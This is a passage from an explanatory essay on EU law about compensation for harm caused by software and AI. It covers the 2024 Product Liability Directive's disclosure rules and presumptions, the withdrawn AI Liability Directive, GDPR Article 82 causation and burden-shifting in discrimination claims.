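A person harmed by software may want compensation more than an explanation. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) of the European Parliament and Council, the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they weren't at fault, and it counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. The original wording, "after 9 December", would have left products first sold on that day under neither directive, and the EU corrected it in May 2026.

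Member states have to adopt national laws by 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer, and five countries had made no known public progress.

The directive covers only death and injury, damage to property, and the loss of private data, so it would not apply to the phone contract. Suppose instead that an insulin pump uses a neural network to choose doses, and one night it gives a patient far too much insulin. The patient has to prove that the pump was defective, that they suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. But the cause might have been the model, a faulty sensor or a mistake the patient made when entering a meal. The patient has no means of producing a complete trace, which would show what data the model received and how they led to the dose.

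The directive first gives the patient access to evidence. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate, and can require it to be presented in a way that is easy to understand. According to the recitals in the Council of the EU's version, the manufacturer may have to create new documents by "compiling or classifying the available evidence". That clearly covers a readable summary of the pump's logs, but it is less clear whether it covers running the model again with different inputs, which would produce new evidence.

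If the evidence is still incomplete, the court can fill some of the gaps with presumptions:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | The pump was defective |
| The pump breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The pump was defective |
| The pump obviously malfunctioned in normal use | The pump was defective |
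| The pump was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of harm | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption was designed for cases where proof is technically or scientifically complex. The recitals mention claims that would require someone "to explain the inner workings of an AI system". The patient has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but doesn't have to explain the system's characteristics or how they make proof harder. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 60% chance the pump was defective, but national law normally requires near certainty. The patient would lose without the presumption, but can win with it unless the manufacturer rebuts it, for example with a log showing that the patient entered 9 grams of carbohydrate as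 90.

The presumption thus takes the place of a trace by making the manufacturer bear the risk that nobody can explain what happened. This is fair, because the manufacturer chose the model and decided what to log. The recitals also treat a product that lacks legally required logging as breaching safety rules, so missing logs can count against the manufacturer. But this applies only where a law requires logging, and the AI Act's duties for medical devices do not start until August 2028.

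A presumption settles who pays without establishing what went wrong. The patient may be compensated while thousands of other people keep using the same pump. The manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the pump was under its control, though member states may restrict this defence. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than the directive's "excessive difficulties", which could conflict with the aim of uniform rules.

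### What remains for the phone company's applicant

The applicant can't use the Product Liability Directive because its recitals exclude purely financial loss and discrimination. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for fault-based claims under national law, might have helped. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) explains that the proposal would have let courts order the disclosure of technical documentation, even before a lawsuit, and presume a causal link once the claimant had proved the other elements of the claim.

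The proposal also had gaps, since its recitals suggested that it didn't cover damage "caused by a human assessment" when the AI system only advised the person who decided. The phone company could have pointed to an employee's signature, although the article argues that courts might have rejected this defence if the employee had relied heavily on the score.

The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it saw no prospect of an agreement, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). It said it would consider a revised proposal or another approach. The European Parliament's internal market committee had also opposed the proposal, calling such a directive premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*. *Anatomy of a Fall* concludes that the withdrawal hurts victims more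 than businesses, since companies would have had to deal with different national liability laws anyway.

The applicant can still claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR. If the refusal forced them to take a contract elsewhere that costs 15 euros a month more for two years, they lost 360 euros. They have to prove the loss and that a breach of the GDPR caused it. The supplier has to prove that it handled the data properly or wasn't responsible for the mistake. Factor tracing is direct evidence of causation here, because without the other person's missed payment the score would have been 50 and the company would have offered the contract.

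The same claim is much harder to prove if a language model made the decision. In the earlier example, the model refused the letter in 70 runs out of 100 with the missed payment and in 40 without it. If removing a missed payment never turns an acceptance into a refusal, the mistake caused 30 of the 70 refusals, or 43%. A court that requires the mistake to be more likely than not the cause of the refusal would dismiss this claim and those of all other applicants in the same position, even though the mistake harmed nearly half of them. The GDPR contains no presumption of causation.

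Applicants who suspect ethnic discrimination are in a better position, because the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 requires the company to prove that there was none once they establish facts that suggest it. The Court of Justice had already linked this shift in the burden of proof to opacity in 1989, in a case about pay at the Danish company Danfoss. Men there earned 6.85% more than women on average, and employees couldn't tell how the company calculated their pay supplements. The Court held that an employer with a completely opaque pay system has to prove that it doesn't discriminate, once a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees.

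By the same logic, the phone company might have to justify a model that nobody can explain on the basis of approval rates of 70% and 50% alone. But an individual applicant doesn't have those figures. In 2012 the Court held that a rejected job applicant had no right to see whom the employer had hired, although a judge could take into account the employer's refusal to give any information.

### Which duty needs which kind of transparency

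In the table, "disclosure" means telling people that a system exists and how it works in general.

| Duty | Disclosure | Records | Factor tracing | Audit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove compliance (GDPR, Articles 5(2), 24 and 35) | Partly | Essential | Sometimes useful | Needed to test fairness | The company need not publish its proof |
| Avoid unlawful automated decisions (GDPR, Article 22) | Not enough | Essential to prove human review | Can't cure a breach | Useful | Token reviews can look genuine on paper |
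| Announce automated decisions (GDPR, Articles 13 and 14) | Essential | Useful | Not needed | Not needed | The notice covers no individual result |
| Explain a decision on request (GDPR, Article 15) | Not enough | Essential | Essential, but without exact weights | Useful to check the explanation | The person can't easily verify it |
| Give reasons (Charter, Articles 41 and 47) | Not enough | Essential | Needed if software decides, along with a justification | Rarely needed | Private companies are exempt |
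| State parameters and weights (French law) | Essential | Essential | Essential | Not needed | No set method, and an exception for universities |
| Compensate for defective products (Directive 2024/2853) | Not enough | Essential | A presumption can replace it | Useful | Financial loss and discrimination are excluded |
| Compensate for a GDPR breach (Article 82) | Not enough | Essential | Often decisive for causation | Rarely needed | No presumption of causation |
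| Disprove ethnic discrimination (Race Equality Directive) | Not enough | Essential | Useful, but can miss indirect effects | Essential | Applicants seldom have the group figures |
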